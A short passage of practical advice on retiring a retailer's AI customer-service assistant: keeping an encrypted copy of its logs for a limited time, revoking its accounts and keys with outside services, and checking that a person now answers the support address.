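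When the retailer retires the assistant, deleting all of those logs immediately would protect customers' data but destroy the evidence of any attack discovered later. The retailer could keep a restricted, encrypted copy for a fixed period and delete the rest. It should also cancel the assistant's accounts with the model provider, the mail service and the refund service, then try each old key to confirm that it no longer works. Finally, it should send an e-mail to the support address and confirm that a person answers it.
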